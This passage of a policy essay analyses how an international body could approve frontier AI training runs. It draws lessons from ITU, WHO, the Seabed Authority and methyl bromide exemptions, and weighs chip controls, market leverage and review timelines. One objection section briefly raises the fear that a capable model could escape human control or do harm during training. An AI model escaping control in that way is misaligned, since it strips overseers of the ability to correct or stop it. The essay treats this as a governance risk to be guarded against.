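| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by waiting. Going ahead is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore go ahead and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by waiting. A rule about who goes first was enough for the satellite operators, but it would not help here, because the developer that has to wait would still gain by cheating.

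Guterres made a similar point about voluntary pauses in September, warning that they would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Three things could change the result:

- **A penalty.** Going ahead always gains a developer 1, so an expected penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice.
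- **Repetition.** Suppose that each developer would respond to cheating by never waiting again. Waiting then pays if developers value each round at more than a third as much as the one before. But a developer that expects a single training run to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear retaliation.
- **Shared danger.** Suppose that a disaster would cost each developer 100. Going ahead stops being worthwhile for a developer that thinks its own run has more than a 1% chance of causing one.

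The shared danger of frontier AI most resembles radio interference, because it can deter developers without an outsider having to punish anyone. But the deterrent depends on how dangerous a developer thinks its *own* training run is. If developer A puts the risk at 0.5% for its own run and 5% for developer B's, A still goes ahead, since waiting would not stop B. Developers also disagree about the risk. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An agreement that relied on fear alone would have to persuade the least worried developer. Belfield hopes that tests of each new generation of models will provide evidence that governments can agree on, and such tests could also help persuade developers.

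### Buyers and markets that require approval

WHO's experience suggests that buyers can gain leverage without a treaty. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in November that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the summit that every buyer's ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica.

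Trager and colleagues would go much further and have members ban imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. Members could also make imposing these bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own access. That condition would make a trade ban harder to ignore than a CITES suspension.

Having buyers refuse unapproved AI would work only if governments could tell which AI had gone into a product, and a customs officer cannot see which model was used to design a car. Buyers would also have to be willing to do without. Donors could refuse an unlisted HIV medicine because they could usually buy a listed one, but a country that refuses the best AI model may put its own companies at a disadvantage. A developer with a large home market could ignore buyers elsewhere. Refusing to buy would also not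 restrain a developer that keeps a model for its own use or gives it away for anyone to download.

A smaller version looks more achievable. Governments could agree to buy only independently evaluated models for hospitals, power grids and their own offices, and ask banks to do the same. WHO's list also started small, as advice to one UN buyer, and 15 years later became a condition of much larger funding. Such a scheme would pay for evaluators and give them practice, but it would not stop dangerous training.

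### Trade in advanced chips

Researchers favor chips most as a source of leverage, because few companies can make them. Belfield points out that each sensitive good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. If those companies' governments all blocked sales to an unapproved developer, it would struggle to find chips elsewhere.

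Withholding chip exports has the same weakness as the narcotics treaty's export ban, which does nothing to a country that makes its own morphine. American companies design the leading AI chips, so withholding exports puts little pressure on American developers. China already faces American export controls and might see an international chip agreement as more of the same policy, which would give it another reason to build its own supply. The more often governments restrict chip exports in trade disputes, the less leverage an approval body will have later.

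For chips to support an impartial body, the United States and the other main suppliers would have to apply the body's decisions to their own developers and stop withholding chips from approved foreign developers for commercial or strategic reasons. No supplier has offered to do this. Belfield also accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the approach much less compelling.

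### Exemption from a general ban

Some researchers would start from a ban. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would let only an international consortium train models above 10²⁴. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would ban development that poses an "unacceptable" risk, rather than training above a fixed threshold, until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

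These numbers are already out of date. Belfield estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and developers have trained much larger models since. A ban at these levels would therefore have to roll back an existing industry. Governments have phased out CFCs and methyl bromide, but they set the deadlines years ahead and users had alternatives.

The countries with frontier developers would have to accept the ban and then stand to lose by leaving it. An AI ban would probably need restrictions on chips or markets to do what the Montreal Protocol's trade limits did, so it would depend on the sources of leverage already described. Guterres has said that the aim is not to stop innovation, which suggests that the UN's framework will not start from a ban.

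### Four features to copy or change

**Sponsoring states.** An approval body could require an AI developer to have a government sponsor its application, and could then hold that government responsible. But the Seabed Authority has failed for 15 years to settle what it means for a state to control a company. A developer might register in one country, rent a data centre in a second and get its money from a third. The safest rule would require sponsorship from both the country where the developer has its headquarters and the country where it trains the model, so that it could not avoid a strict government by using data centres in a more lenient country. Both governments might still want the project to succeed, so the body would need its own evidence.

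**Deadlines.** Developers would have reason to hoard AI approvals, like places in the satellite queue, only if the body limited the total amount of training, as it might under Al Ramiah and colleagues' production quotas. Even without a limit, approvals should expire quickly because they go out of date. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given model every eight months, a developer that waited 16 months to start an approved run of 10²⁶ operations would get a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁶ at the time of approval. The ITU's seven-year deadline would be far too long, and six months might be more sensible.

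**Emergency procedures.** An AI body might occasionally need to approve something quickly, as WHO does through its emergency listing, for example if a new model could find and repair software flaws that criminals were already exploiting. More often it would need to stop something quickly. The Paris Call's shutdown promise would help, but somebody must have the power to order the shutdown. The Radio Regulations Board had no such power over Starlink, whereas WHO could suspend UN supply of Covaxin within three weeks of an inspection. An AI body's technical staff could have a similar power to suspend an approval for, say, 30 days, unless governments extended the suspension. The time limit would make the power easier for governments to accept.

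**Collective exemptions.** Permission to use methyl bromide ended each year unless the applicant could justify it again. This was the most useful part of the system, and an AI body could copy it without a ban by approving a model's use for a limited period and asking for new evidence at renewal. Having governments vote on applications, as they did for methyl bromide, would be riskier. Farmers needed less methyl bromide each year, so decisions got easier, but developers are likely to ask for more computation each year. Governments would also be voting on their rivals' most valuable projects, and would want to see the plans. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use monitoring to obtain developers' technology. Independent experts bound to secrecy, like those at the Seabed Authority, would be better reviewers.

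### Decision times and the pace of AI

Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. At the faster rate, a company would start a new run every six months. The existing bodies would struggle to keep up:

| Decision | Time | Number of six-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's short review of the first lenacapavir products | 36 days | 0.2 |
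| Seabed Authority's approval of UK Seabed Resources | 64 days | 0.4 |
| WHO's emergency listing of Covaxin | 198 days | 1.1 |
| ITU's publication of a coordination request, March 2026 | 14 months | 2.3 |
| WHO's full assessment of a medicine, 2025 median | 473 days | 2.6 |

The problem would be the wait for approval, rather than the number of applications. If ten companies each applied twice a year and every review took 175 days, the median for WHO's own share of the work on a medicine, the body would have about ten cases open at a time. But each company would spend almost all of the six months between applications waiting for a decision.

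Much of the review could happen alongside the developer's own work. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the body could assess the plan before training starts. It could also test the model during training, as Belfield suggests, similar to how WHO reviewed vaccine data while trials were still under way. Changes after approval would be harder to manage, because the body would need a rule for which improvements to a model require a new review.

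The rules themselves could go out of date even faster. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while Heim and Koessler think it may need revision every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Radio conferences and the Seabed Authority's members take far longer than that to agree on rules, so an AI treaty would have to let a technical body change the thresholds. Similarly, the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note.

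### Objections to the analogies

The most serious objection is that existing bodies can recover from their mistakes. WHO listed HIV medicines based on unreliable data, then removed them, and patients switched to others. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control. If a body makes 20 decisions a year, and each has a 1% chance of letting through a catastrophic model, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years is 63%. Even at 0.1% per decision, it is about 10%.

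No current test is that reliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not act as a "certification" of safety. Miotti and Wasil respond that developers should have to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, so the body would refuse when in doubt. Such a body would be very different from existing ones, which hardly ever refuse.

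Supporters can reply that the same models would go ahead without the body, which is a good answer as long as approval does not make everyone else less careful. The body could also reduce the damage from mistakes by approving training, internal use, restricted access and public download separately. It could then usually reverse an early mistake, although a thief could still copy the model, and a dangerous model might do harm during training.

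It is also doubtful whether a body with nearly 200 members could control a technology that so few of them have. Guterres told the Barbados summit that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. A bargain is easier to reach among a few parties, and Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary. But the two countries could also refuse to join, or insist on a veto. The Seabed Authority's voting rules included a similar concession to large investors and consumers, and the United States still did not join. If the United States and China would join only with a veto over refusals, the body might be able to constrain only its other members.

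AI's military value, which strawberries, parrots and generic medicines lack, makes the bargain harder still. Trager and colleagues would exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, and see civilian rules as a testing ground for later military ones. The ITU has lasted despite a similar exemption for military radio, but a military transmitter is no more dangerous to other countries without ITU approval, whereas a secret military model might be exactly what they fear. A company could also escape review by moving its training run into a defence contract. The exclusion may be necessary to get any agreement, but governments would need to limit it to projects under direct state control and declare at least how much computation these used.

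Belfield tries to answer three other criticisms of the nuclear analogy. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger. Belfield replies that the leading ones already treat frontier AI as a possible threat to national security. That is true, but a government can regard AI as a threat and conclude that it should build the most powerful model first. The second criticism is that software is too intangible to control. Belfield answers that training is physical even if the finished model is not, which is a strong argument for requiring approval for training as well as release. The third is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield points to its record on inspections and its membership, which includes 92% of UN countries. Membership is weak evidence, though, because the countries that developed nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have to leave the IAEA to do so.

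The last objection is that the clearest success, the end of critical uses of methyl bromide, depended on substitutes. The most capable AI model has no obvious substitute, because its value comes from being ahead of other models. This is a strong objection to a ban with shrinking exemptions, but a weaker one to a body that approves most applications once developers have met a safety standard. Vaccine makers had no substitute for WHO's list either, and they met its standards to get on it. Developers under such a body would need an affordable way to meet the standard. But nobody has yet shown how a developer could prove that a frontier model is safe, and until somebody does, an honest body would have to either approve models it could not vouch for or refuse all of them.
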